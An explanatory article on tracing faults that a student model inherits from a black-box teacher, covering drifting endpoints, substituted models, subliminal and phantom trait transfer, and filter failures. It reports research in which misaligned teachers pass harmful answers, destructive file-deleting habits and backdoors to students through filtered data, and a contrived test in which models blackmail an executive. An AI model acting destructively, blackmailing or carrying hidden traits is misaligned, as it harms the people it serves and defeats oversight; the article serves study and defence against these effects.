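The developer writes 200 questions about successive percentage changes, samples one answer to each, and counts the answers that add the percentages. The figures below are invented. The two cases differ only in the teacher's results when the developer queries it today.

| Model tested | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 4% (8 of 200) | 4% (8 of 200) |
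| Teacher, queried today | 31% (62) | 3% (6) |
| Student after distillation | 27% (54) | 27% (54) |
| Student of another teacher, same prompts | 6% (12) | 6% (12) |

Case A supports a copied teacher error. The student rarely added percentages before distillation, so its earlier training does not explain the fault by itself. The prompts don't either, since the other teacher's student trained on the same ones. Relative to that other teacher, the original teacher's responses account for $27-6=21$ percentage points. The 95% margin of error is

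$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.27\times0.73}{200}+\frac{0.06\times0.94}{200}}\approx0.07,$$

so the effect probably lies between 14 and 28 points. This margin covers chance in the questions and sampled answers but not the variation between training runs. The same calculation shows that the gaps between 4% and 6% and between 31% and 27% are too small to interpret.

Comparing which questions the two models fail on would help. If their errors were independent, the teacher's 62 and the student's 54 would overlap on about 17 questions ($200\times0.31\times0.27$). An overlap of 45 would be far more than chance, but it could also arise without inheritance if some questions lead almost any model to add. In that case, the other teacher's student should fail on those questions too, which can be checked.

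Some doubt remains even in case A. The other teacher may have explained compounding so carefully that it prevented an error the prompts would otherwise have caused. Repeating the comparison with a third teacher would test that. The numbers also don't show why the original teacher adds percentages, which could be due to its training or its provider's system prompt.

In case B, the teacher's role is easy to miss because the teacher hardly ever makes the error itself. Replacing its responses with another teacher's lowers the student's error rate from 27% to 6%, so something about the original responses matters. The next step is to read the stored training data and count how many of the relevant responses add percentages.

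If about 30% of them do, there are three main explanations. The service may have changed since the developer collected the data, through an update, a new system prompt, different sampling settings or another model answering some requests. The teacher may add percentages only when a question has the wording of the training prompts, which the developer can check by sending those prompts again. Or the filter may have favoured the few faulty responses. If 3% of the raw responses were faulty, the filter would have had to keep faulty ones at about twelve times the rate of sound ones to bring their share up to 27%:

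$$\frac{0.27/0.73}{0.03/0.97}\approx12.$$

A check of the final answer would not normally do that, but a strong preference for short responses might.

If the stored responses all compound correctly, the student did not copy the error from them. It may have been too weak to follow this teacher's method but able to follow the other teacher's simpler steps. Swapping teachers would then lower the fault rate, just as it does when the error is copied, so the retraining test can't separate the two cases. Training a larger student on the original responses can separate them. Sampling the student several times on each question, as Zhu and colleagues do, also helps, because scattered wrong answers would point to a weak student rather than a learned shortcut. A later training stage may also have affected the two students differently, which the checkpoints taken straight after distillation would show.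 The responses might even pass on a tendency to add percentages without containing an example of it.

### Two teachers with identical answers

Even with a complete set of stored responses, it may be impossible to tell why a teacher made an error. For example, two teachers might answer a set of training prompts that all involve small percentages. The first wrongly learned during its own training to add successive percentages. The second can compound them correctly, but its provider's hidden system prompt asks for quick estimates, and adding small percentages gives a good estimate. Both answer 5% when asked about a rise of 2% followed by one of 3%, and they write exactly the same text for every other training prompt too.

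Call the training set $D$. The developer wants to know which teacher wrote it, and by Bayes' rule

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{mistaken}\mid D)}{\Pr(\text{estimating}\mid D)}=\frac{\Pr(D\mid\text{mistaken})}{\Pr(D\mid\text{estimating})}\times\frac{\Pr(\text{mistaken})}{\Pr(\text{estimating})}.$$

Both teachers would have written $D$ with the same probability, so the middle fraction is 1 and the data leave the developer's initial guess unchanged. Examining the student does not help either, because training on the same data produces the same student whichever teacher wrote the text, provided the starting weights, settings and random seed are also the same and the software gives repeatable results.

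A question outside the training set can distinguish the mistaken teacher from the estimating teacher. If a price doubles and then doubles again, it has risen by 300%. The mistaken teacher adds 100% and 100% and answers 200%. The estimating teacher answers 300%, because the sum is no longer a reasonable estimate. The developer could ask the estimating teacher for exact calculations and collect the data again, but would need to replace the mistaken teacher. The student's own answer to the doubling question doesn't show which teacher it learned from, because it depends on how the student generalised from text that both teachers could have written.

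*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) defines two APIs as equivalent only if their response distributions match on all prompts. A training set covers a tiny share of possible prompts, often with a single response to each, so it shows only part of the teacher's behaviour. To find out more, the developer has to query the teacher that generated the data, but that model may no longer be available under the same name.

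### Models that change under one name

Comparing a teacher's answers from March with those from September assumes that the same request has the same output distribution in both months. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) calls this assumption time invariance and notes that research relies on it implicitly.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses through which providers offer particular models, for changes. They sent each endpoint the letter "x" every hour for more than four months and requested one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. They averaged these log probabilities over windows of 24 queries and flagged a change when neighbouring windows differed far more than usual for that endpoint. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

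Chauvin and colleagues flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes came at random at that rate, about one in five three-month data collections would include one. All but three of the changes affected open-weight models, and none occurred on the 19 OpenAI endpoints. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. They report that two providers did not reply and two declined to give details. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the log probabilities that the method requires.

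Providers sometimes confirm that outputs changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that affected its API in August and September of that year while the model names stayed the same. One sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests, 0.8% at first and 16% in the worst hour, to servers configured for much longer inputs. Another occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not fit the context, which put Thai or Chinese characters in English answers and obvious syntax errors in code. The third could make the sampling software drop the most probable token. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A student trained on code collected in those weeks could have learned syntax errors that its teacher made only during that period.

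Some changes show up only in a model's judgements. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, put the same political questions to five chatbot configurations twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026. On five days in the week before the release of Claude Opus 5.5, the older Opus 5 became markedly more neutral. At its high-effort setting, it gave 8.0% of presidential actions a score of zero, compared with 0.3% on the other days before the release. Its reported knowledge cutoff stayed the same throughout, and Anthropic's published system prompt did not change. Mistral's chatbot changed in a single step when Vasilyev's account moved to a new interface, and its comments became three to four times longer. The study used consumer apps, so it does not show that the APIs changed too. But a student model can inherit traits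 such as greater caution and longer answers from its teacher.

Dated versions can drift as well, although developers choose them because they are supposed to stay fixed. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) tracked the length of answers from such versions, controlling for the opposing model, prompt length and whether the prompt was in English. Answers from OpenAI's gpt-4-0125-preview became about 4% shorter each month over six and a half months, while those from gpt-4-0314 stayed level for thirteen months. Changes in what users asked could explain part of the drift. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) kept the task constant, asking GPT models to predict the same property of materials over 18 months, and saw the typical error shift by nearly half a unit in one day after an endpoint change in November 2024. Over a shorter period, *Agents of Discovery* (2025) ran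 GPT-4.1 on one task for five days and found its average results relatively stable.

Buying access from a reseller adds the risk that the teacher is a different model from the one advertised. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 unofficial services, often used where official access is blocked or expensive, whose endpoints appeared in the code of 187 research papers. They audited 24 endpoints from three of these services, using questions whose answers tend to differ between models, and 11 failed this identity check. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82%, while the versions sold by the three services scored about 37%. Zhang and colleagues caution that a lower score does not prove substitution, since an unstable service could also cause it, and that even a failed identity check is only supporting evidence.

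A provider that substitutes another model for only some requests is harder to catch, partly because honest providers also run the same model in different ways. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes an audit that uses only the returned text. The auditor runs a copy of the advertised model and measures how surprising each response is under that model, in standard deviations from its typical output. The auditor then makes one temperature adjustment for the whole batch, which corrects for most differences in settings, and counts the responses that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising. With 200 requests, the audit detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings, and it wrongly flagged honest endpoints in at most 6.9% of trials. In one test setting, it never detected a 10% substitution by an older version of the same model.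 The audit requires the advertised model's weights, so it can't be used on a closed teacher.

Claude Fable 5's fallback option, which sends declined requests to another model, can mix teachers even within a single rollout. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that if Claude Fable 5 refuses partway through a streamed response, the fallback model continues from the text already written. For about an hour afterwards, later turns of the conversation may go straight to the fallback model without a marker in the content, and only the response's metadata shows which model wrote them.

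A substantial share of a teacher's responses can come from a fallback model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai, reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back to Claude Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index. The substitutions are also concentrated in certain subjects. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* says that in the Claude apps, requests about biology currently fall back to Opus 5 and requests about offensive cybersecurity to Opus 4.8. A student that makes a certain mistake only in biology might therefore have learned it from a model other than the teacher named in the dataset.

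### Records to keep

Each control test depends on something that the developer must save at the time, because it is often impossible to reconstruct later.

| Record | Use in debugging |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, provider and endpoint | Querying the same teacher again, or confirming that it has gone |
| Date and time of every request | Matching faulty responses to known incidents; restoring the date in the prompt |
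| Full prompts, including the system prompt | Repeating requests; giving another teacher the same prompts |
| Temperature, length limits, reasoning effort and fallback settings | Separating a change of settings from a change of model |
| Raw responses with metadata, including those the filter rejected | Counting the fault in the data; checking the filter; finding responses by a second model |
| Random seeds, data order and settings of the student's training | Repeating a run with only one thing changed |
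| Checkpoints before distillation and after each stage | Finding when the fault appeared |

Raw responses matter most with a black-box teacher, because the developer may be unable to generate them again. *Agents of Discovery* reported in 2025 that OpenAI's API did not let users set a random seed, the number that makes sampling repeatable. Even where an API accepts a seed, the seed can't bring back a model version that the provider has changed or retired. Open-weight models can be run again with exactly the same results. When Zahran and colleagues fixed the date along with the rest of the set-up, repeated runs matched byte for byte.

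Common tools don't save all of this by default. Zahran and colleagues examined eleven widely used evaluation tools and leaderboards and found that none fixed the date in the prompt. Of 16 published papers that used models with such templates, 13 named the graphics processor but none stated the date. Inspect, an evaluation tool from the British government's AI Security Institute, does record which model produced each response when a fallback is in use.

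Developers can also record the teacher's behaviour by sending it a fixed set of reference prompts at the start and end of data collection and at regular intervals in between. Where log probabilities are available, this can be very cheap. Chauvin and colleagues put the cost of hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1's prices at \$0.14 a year. If only text is available, the developer needs more prompts and several samples of each, and should include the kinds of questions the student will have to answer. In case B, reference answers from the time of collection would show whether the teacher's fault rate was already as low as 3% when it wrote the training data.

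## Can a trait pass through data that shows no sign of it?

A model can inherit a fault from its teacher's responses even when the fault isn't visible in them, so searching the stored responses may not reveal it. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model trained only on lists of numbers came to prefer owls because the model that wrote the numbers preferred owls. The study, which called this effect subliminal learning, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

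### Owls and numbers

Cloud and colleagues made a teacher by giving one copy of a model a system prompt that told it to love owls, although fine-tuning also works. They asked the teacher to continue lists of numbers and discarded every reply that broke a strict format, so that only numbers and punctuation remained. Then they fine-tuned a student, a fresh copy of the original model, on the remaining replies without the owl prompt, and asked it for its favourite animal in many different wordings. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) reused the code in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They sampled 30,000 replies of up to ten numbers from each teacher and trained each student on 10,000 that passed the filter.

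With GPT-4.1 as both teacher and student, a student fine-tuned on numbers written by the teacher named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). A control student, whose teacher had no favourite, named it 12% of the time, so fine-tuning on numbers alone does not explain the higher rate. Code written by the teacher also carried the preference.

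Harmful traits passed in the same way. Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from lists written by a misaligned teacher, meaning one that gives harmful answers. Students trained on the filtered lists still gave harmful answers. In another version, the misaligned teacher solved maths problems step by step, and the filter kept only correct solutions whose reasoning looked harmless. Students trained on these solutions also became misaligned, while students of ordinary teachers did not.

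Cloud and colleagues looked for signs of the traits by reading many examples and asking language models to classify them, but neither method worked reliably. In the open-weight reproduction, a simple statistical classifier could barely tell a panda-loving teacher's lists from ordinary ones, scoring 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Ordinary prose can also carry a trait. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) tested paraphrases, with strict checks that they kept the original meaning. Training on them raised a student's preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins, and by 18.1 points when it explicitly contradicted the preference.

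### Why unrelated outputs can carry a trait

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the prompts are about.

Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights and $L_T$ the loss that gives the teacher its trait. A small training step of size $\varepsilon$ takes the teacher to $\theta_T=\theta_0+\varepsilon d$, where $d=-\nabla L_T(\theta_0)$. Write $f(\theta,x)$ for a model's outputs on an unrelated input $x$, and $J$ for the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the weights at $\theta_0$. For small $\varepsilon$, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by

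$$f(\theta_T,x)-f(\theta_0,x)\approx\varepsilon Jd.$$

The student now takes one step of size $\eta$ to reduce half the squared difference between these outputs. Its weights change by

$$\Delta\theta_S=\eta J^{\top}\big(f(\theta_T,x)-f(\theta_0,x)\big)\approx\eta\varepsilon J^{\top}Jd,$$

and the overlap between this change and the teacher's is

$$d\cdot\Delta\theta_S\approx\eta\varepsilon\,\lVert Jd\rVert^2\ge0.$$

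Since $d$ points downhill on the trait loss, the student's trait loss falls by about the same amount, $\eta\varepsilon\lVert Jd\rVert^2$. It doesn't fall if $Jd=0$, which means the trait made no difference to the teacher's outputs on $x$.

The argument assumes that the teacher and student start with identical weights, that the teacher then changes only slightly, and that the student takes a single small training step on the teacher's exact outputs. Text contains only samples of those outputs, but training on enough samples moves the student in the same direction, with some noise.

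A hypothetical model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows why the student's starting point matters. Its output on an unrelated prompt is $a+b$, and $b$ alone sets the strength of the trait. A teacher and a student both start at $a=b=1$. Trait training raises the teacher's $b$ to 1.2, so its output is 2.2 while the student's is still 2.0. Training the student to match 2.2 by gradient descent raises both its weights equally, to 1.1, so it gains half of the teacher's increase in the trait. Another student starts at $a=1.5$ and $b=1$, with an output of 2.5. Training it to match the same teacher lowers both weights by 0.15, which leaves $b$ at 0.85 and the trait weaker than before.

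Real distillation takes many steps, and the theorem covers only the first. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem doesn't guarantee that later steps stay aligned once the teacher has moved far from the shared start.

### Digits learned from noise

Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in a small image classifier, using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and a few spare outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained the teacher on the digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student started from the same random weights as the teacher. It learned to recognise digits even though it was trained only to match the teacher's spare outputs, on inputs that were not handwritten digits.

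*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) formally describes the set-up, in which the same internal layers produce both the digit outputs and the spare outputs. When the teacher learns digits, those layers change, which also changes the spare outputs. A student that matches the spare outputs adjusts its own layers, which also feed its digit outputs.

In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated the experiment 100 times with three spare outputs and images of random noise. The students recognised 55.3% of digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing, but individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

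Kitkana and Arora also checked whether the theorem's alignment lasts beyond the first step. At 78% of steps, the update that matched the spare outputs also pointed towards better digit recognition. The alignment was weak, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction. When they removed this small component from each update, accuracy fell to 10.1%, although the student matched the spare outputs as well as before. This is strong evidence that the weak alignment causes the transfer in this network. But the removal requires labelled digits, so a developer could use it only against a trait they already knew about.

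### Teachers with a different or unknown ancestry

In the original experiments, number lists from GPT-4.1 nano changed students built on GPT-4.1 nano but not students built on Qwen2.5. Cloud and colleagues took this as evidence that the lists contain patterns specific to one model rather than a general meaning that any capable model could learn. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint.

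*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a more detailed explanation, in which the student learns a version of the teacher's steering vector because doing so makes the teacher's text easier to predict. A steering vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that brings out a trait when researchers add it. The study tested this explanation by adding one model's vector while that model predicted another's text. Within the Olmo 3 family, the vectors improved predictions of the other model's numbers. Olmo's vectors made Qwen's numbers harder to predict, so training on Qwen's lists would not push an Olmo student to learn them.

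A developer who distils from a commercial model into another company's open-weight model is therefore fairly safe from the strong form of the effect. However, companies seldom publish which checkpoint a commercial model came from, and the teacher and the student's base model may share one if they come from the same company. The teacher and student could also share a base if the teacher is an open-weight model that a reseller is secretly serving.

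The owl experiment offers a rough test of whether the teacher and student share a base model. The developer could prompt the teacher to love owls, train the student on number lists the teacher generates, and check whether the student picks up the preference. A negative result would mean little unless the student did pick it up from a prompted copy of its own base model, since some models barely show the effect.

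A trait can sometimes transfer between models with different ancestry. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small open models whose training histories differ in known ways. They fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal, trained students on the teachers' filtered number lists, and counted how many students gave the animal a higher probability than every control student did. The table shows the share of students that met this test and the median rise among them. "Starting weights" here means the random weights before pretraining.

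| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia and one Olmo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer was statistically significant in every row, so it does not require shared weights, but the effect was typically small without them. Tang and colleagues add that the strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

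A trait can pass between different models when the student trains on the teacher's probabilities. With on-policy distillation, a preference for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. Much of the signal came from the probabilities of the animal names. In one variant that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, leaving the names out of the loss removed almost all transfer from a 160-million-parameter Pythia model to a 410-million-parameter one. This kind of distillation isn't possible with a black-box teacher, because its probabilities aren't available.

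A model's ability to teach a trait also turned out to be separate from its ability to acquire one. In the experiments with probabilities, a Pythia checkpoint from step 2,000 of pretraining passed its preference to later checkpoints but acquired almost nothing from them. A model that doesn't pick up a trait from lists it generated itself may therefore still be a dangerous teacher for another model.

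Tang and colleagues also found a visible trace in some of the lists. They replaced every number with a random draw, in which each number was as likely to appear as it was to start one of the teacher's lists. In Pythia, these artificial lists retained 40–92% of the transfer. Much of the signal in Pythia was therefore in simple frequencies that can be counted. In Olmo, the artificial lists retained 5–36%. Earlier studies of larger chat models found that shuffling numbers between replies sharply reduced transfer, which suggests that those models rely more on the order of the numbers.

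### How much the effect varies

Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the animal result in Qwen2.5-7B but found that the effect varied widely across models and traits. It was weaker in Gemma3-4B and almost absent in Ministral-8B. Preferences for politicians transferred more strongly than preferences for animals. A Qwen student trained on number lists from a teacher that favoured Trump named Trump in about 78% of completions, compared with 0.06% for the control. Yet Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on lists from teachers that favoured those animals. Preferences also transferred through chess moves, though usually less strongly than through numbers.

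The effect grew stronger when van der Weijden and colleagues went from three-digit to one-digit numbers, perhaps because the signal is concentrated in fewer tokens. They had expected shorter numbers to carry less information and weaken the effect. Simplifying the format of the data is therefore not a safeguard. In *Imprinting*, Ministral students picked up some of their teacher's attitude to harm from data that consisted of correct reasoning, so Ministral's result does not show that the model is immune in general.

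More data can make a trait stronger and more specific. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained students on 1,000 to 40,000 independently generated examples and compared each with a control trained on the same amount of neutral data. With 1,000 examples, the student's preference for the teacher's favourite animal rose more than its preference for any alternative for only 2 of 16 animals. A teacher that loved tigers, for example, might produce a student that preferred lions. With 40,000 examples, preference for the teacher's favourite rose most for 14 of 16.

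When the teacher had an "evil" system prompt, its students' rate of unsafe answers rose from 10.7% with 10,000 examples to 23.0% with 20,000 and 33.7% with 40,000. The control's rate was 2.0%. Judge models produced these figures, and human judges gave similar ones.

Dong and colleagues fixed the total at 60,000 training rows and varied how many of them were unique. Transfer grew with the number of unique examples, so the amount of training was not the only factor. A developer who checks a small pilot dataset for inherited traits may therefore find none, or find a different one from what the full dataset will produce.

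### Unsafe habits in agents

Animal preferences are harmless and, as *Nature Asia* notes, much simpler than most traits developers worry about. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested a habit with practical consequences by training Llama-3.1-8B to delete files and accounts even when a reversible action was available. This teacher then wrote 400 plans for safe tasks, such as listing directories. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "delete", "wipe" or "purge", and trained another copy of Llama on the rest.

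On 100 ambiguous tasks, such as handling an account that had broken the rules, the student chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model. Part of the increase came from the format of the data, since students learned from the teacher's short plans to act at once instead of investigating. The rate was 6.9% for a control student whose teacher was trained in the same format but only on reversible actions, and 16.4% for a student whose teacher was trained on random harmless tasks.

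The controls mattered less in a second test, where the agent could look up information before acting and its actions took effect. In that test, the student destroyed at least one resource in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 11.2% for the matched control and 6.4% for the original model.

The 35.5% is an average over three training seeds, which gave 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. A developer who trained only one student could see a severe problem or a fairly mild one, and a student retrained on another teacher's responses might look better or worse by chance. Removing one plan from the 8.8% student's training data and retraining raised its rate to 27.8%, even though that plan contained a purge command and removing it should, if anything, have made the student safer. Comparing teachers therefore requires several training seeds for each teacher.

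Dang and colleagues also trained three teachers to act destructively mainly when a trigger phrase appeared. The teachers chose destruction first in 18.4%, 34.8% and 64.4% of tasks with the phrase and in 6.0–11.6% without it. Their students didn't inherit the behaviour, with changes between −1.0 and +0.2 percentage points. This is weak evidence that triggered behaviour can't pass to students, because the teachers acted destructively in only half of their training examples, so their habit may have been weaker. *Beyond Owls* (2026) did transfer a backdoor (a behaviour that only a trigger activates) and a tendency to hack in an agent environment, but reports that such transfer depends heavily on the exact set-up.

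### Phantom transfer between model families

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) claim that a hidden preference can pass between unrelated models if the data are ordinary prose instead of numbers. They used a system prompt to make the teacher favour a target, such as Ronald Reagan, Catholicism or the United Kingdom. They also prompted it to give short answers. The teacher then answered questions from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 general instructions.

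Draganov and colleagues used two filters to remove references to the target. One searched for about 100 patterns, such as "British" and "Parliament" for the United Kingdom. The other was a judge model that had been given an explanation of the attack and checked each answer three times. They discarded an answer if any check found any favourable sentiment.

They then asked each student 50 variants of "Name your favourite" with a category such as leader or religion. The table shows how often students of a Gemma-3-12B teacher named the target. Students trained on clean data never named it.

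| Student | Reagan | Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 6% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96% | 12% |

Closed student models were vulnerable too. After Draganov and colleagues deleted a random tenth of Gemma's text, GPT-4.1 trained on the rest still named Reagan 80% of the time. The theorem about shared starting weights can't explain transfer between such different models.

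The data support the objection that the filters miss words associated with the target, so the students learn from a visible signal. In the United Kingdom set, some answers that passed both filters used "bin liners" for rubbish bags or began with "Oh, love, how dreadful". A further judge with more detailed instructions caught these, but GPT-4.1 still named the United Kingdom in 56% of answers after they were removed. Draganov and colleagues suggest that different models learn similar associations between wording and topics during pretraining. This fits their finding that open-ended prompts, which leave the teacher more choice of words, transferred preferences better than narrower ones.

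Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, found the associations by looking at each dataset as a whole. They converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and subtracted the embeddings of clean answers to the same prompt. They averaged these differences over the dataset and looked up the 20 words nearest to the average in a large vocabulary. For GPT-4.1's United Kingdom set, the words from one version of the method included "telly", "bloke" and "Brits".

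When the clean answers came from the same teacher model, the 20 words included one related to the true topic for 97% of datasets, and one related to a given wrong topic for 7%. When the clean answers came from other models, the figures were 57% and 11%, because differences in style between models obscured the signal. A developer using a commercial teacher with a built-in trait would face this harder case, since they have no clean version of the teacher to query. The tests also used datasets in which every answer came from a biased teacher with a single target.

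Phantom transfer is therefore better described as a faint but visible signal spread over thousands of answers than as strict subliminal learning. It is the more relevant risk when debugging a student of a closed teacher, because it doesn't require the two models to share a base model. It can also carry a conditional preference. Draganov and colleagues trained students to favour Catholicism mainly when a prompt mentioned Reagan.

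### Recovering a trait from several students' weights

Comparing a dataset with a vocabulary of topics can reveal a trait only if the trait shows up in word meanings. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, look for unknown traits in the weights of student models instead. They have one teacher write several datasets for different tasks, such as code, number lists and news summaries, and fine-tune a separate copy of the same base model on each. If the teacher has a hidden trait, every student should acquire it to a similar degree, while useful skills should vary with the task.

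For dataset $j$ out of $m$, the change in weights is $\Delta_j=\theta_j-\theta_{\text{base}}$. The method, called STIFLE, computes the average change $\bar\Delta$ and a matrix $S$ that measures how the individual changes vary around it:

$$S=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\Delta_j-\bar\Delta)(\Delta_j-\bar\Delta)^{\top},\qquad \hat u=\frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar\Delta\rVert}.$$

The result, $\hat u$, estimates the trait's direction. Multiplying by $S^{-1}$ shrinks directions along which the students differ widely. With fewer datasets than weights, $S$ has no ordinary inverse, so the calculation takes place within the small space that the students' changes span.

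In an invented example, three students' weights changed by 0.9, 1.2 and 0.9 along the trait direction and by 2, 5 and 8 along a skill direction. The averages are 1 and 5, so the average change points mostly towards the skill. The variances are 0.02 and 6. Dividing each average by its variance gives 50 for the trait and about 0.8 for the skill, so the estimate points almost entirely towards the trait.

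Egan and colleagues prove that the estimate is close to the true trait direction under certain conditions. The trait must be more consistent across datasets than any shared skill, and its strength must not rise and fall with a skill. Task-specific effects must roughly cancel out in the average. The proof also allows at most $m-2$ independent shared skills for $m$ datasets, so nine datasets allow seven, which may be too few for a real training mix.

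They tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with teachers that preferred various animals and ten kinds of data. For each task they could score, they estimated the trait direction from the other nine students and removed it from the student trained on that task. At some removal strength, the preference disappeared and task performance held up. To identify an unknown trait, they made a much larger change along the same direction, and the student began to mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. Still larger changes made its text incoherent.

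That large change pushed the weights the opposite way from the learned preference, and the student also named the animal when asked for its least favourite. The direction may therefore encode the animal as a topic more than a liking for it. A developer could still use it to detect that something has passed from the teacher, but would need a separate test to determine the student's attitude to the animal.

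STIFLE requires the weights of the base model and of several students trained on one teacher's datasets. It needs only text from the teacher, and the developer doesn't have to guess the trait in advance. A developer with a commercial teacher and an open-weight student could therefore run it, but would have to generate several datasets and train a student on each. A developer who fine-tunes a closed model through an API can't, because the provider doesn't release the changed weights. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) describes a "weight lens" that requires less work because it identifies a trait from a single student's weights. It succeeded for nearly every student tested.

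The method always returns a direction, even when there is no trait to find, so someone has to inspect what the direction does. In all of the STIFLE experiments, the traits were animal preferences, and the teacher and student shared a base model. The same system prompt also produced the trait in every dataset, which favours a method that looks for consistency. Egan and colleagues leave triggered traits to future work, and a trait that appears in only some of a teacher's datasets would violate the method's main assumption.

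## Why does deleting the offending examples often fail?

The obvious repair for an inherited fault, deleting the training examples that show it and retraining the student, failed in the owl and Reagan experiments. In those experiments, though, the researchers had deliberately given the teachers a preference. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published an informal study of the same failure in a commercial model, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* The team studied SFT because another Google DeepMind report, *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, attributes most of Gemini's safety-relevant behaviour to SFT and pretraining.

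### Three traits and seven explanations

The study follows three traits that Gemini 3 Flash shows after SFT and Ai2's open model Olmo 3 does not. One is date confusion, in which the reasoning or the answer expresses doubt that the year is 2026. The team measured this with 800 prompts that ask for summaries of documents dated 2026, and a judge model counted the responses that expressed doubt.

The blackmail test modifies a contrived scenario from Anthropic in which a model that handles a company's email discovers an executive's affair and could use it as leverage. The score is the share of rollouts that a judge model classifies as blackmail. To measure negative emotion, the team repeatedly told the model it was wrong, and a judge rated the emotion in its replies from 0 to 10.

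Google DeepMind lists seven reasons why a trait might survive the deletion of the examples that show it.

| Explanation | Why the trait would survive |
|---|---|
| Mild examples | The filter misses responses that show the trait faintly, and the student generalises from them |
| Subliminal learning | Responses with no visible connection to the trait carry it |
| Persona from pretraining | SFT teaches the student that it is Gemini, and it adopts what it read about Gemini in pretraining |
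| Persona from the SFT data | The remaining responses still fit an assistant that has the trait |
| Gaps in the prompts | No SFT prompt covers the test situation, so the student falls back on habits from pretraining |
| Harmful choice of prompts | The prompts push the student towards the trait even with good responses, as a dataset of nothing but trick questions might |
| Fixed in pretraining | Any SFT data would bring the trait out |

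### Changing one part of the training at a time

The team used a method it calls post-training diffing to choose between these explanations. The method starts with two training pipelines, only one of which produces the trait, that use different base models, prompts and responses. Researchers then replace parts of one pipeline with parts of the other, retrain, and see which replacements make the trait disappear.

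The team took 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's SFT data and built four training sets that differed only in the responses. One set kept Olmo's original responses, which the open models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 had written. Each of the other three sets had one response per prompt from a single model, either Gemini 3.1 Pro or one of two Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. The team fine-tuned the base model of Gemini 3 Flash on each set and compared the four students with two models that had gone through their usual SFT.

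| Base model | Prompts | Responses | Date confusion and blackmail | Negative emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini's | Gemini's | Present | High |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Olmo's | Gemini 3.1 Pro's | Persist | Lower |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Olmo's | Kimi's or GLM's | Rise and fall with the teacher's own rate | Lower |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Olmo's | Olmo's | Do not persist | Lower |
| Olmo 3 | Olmo's | Olmo's | Absent | Lower still |

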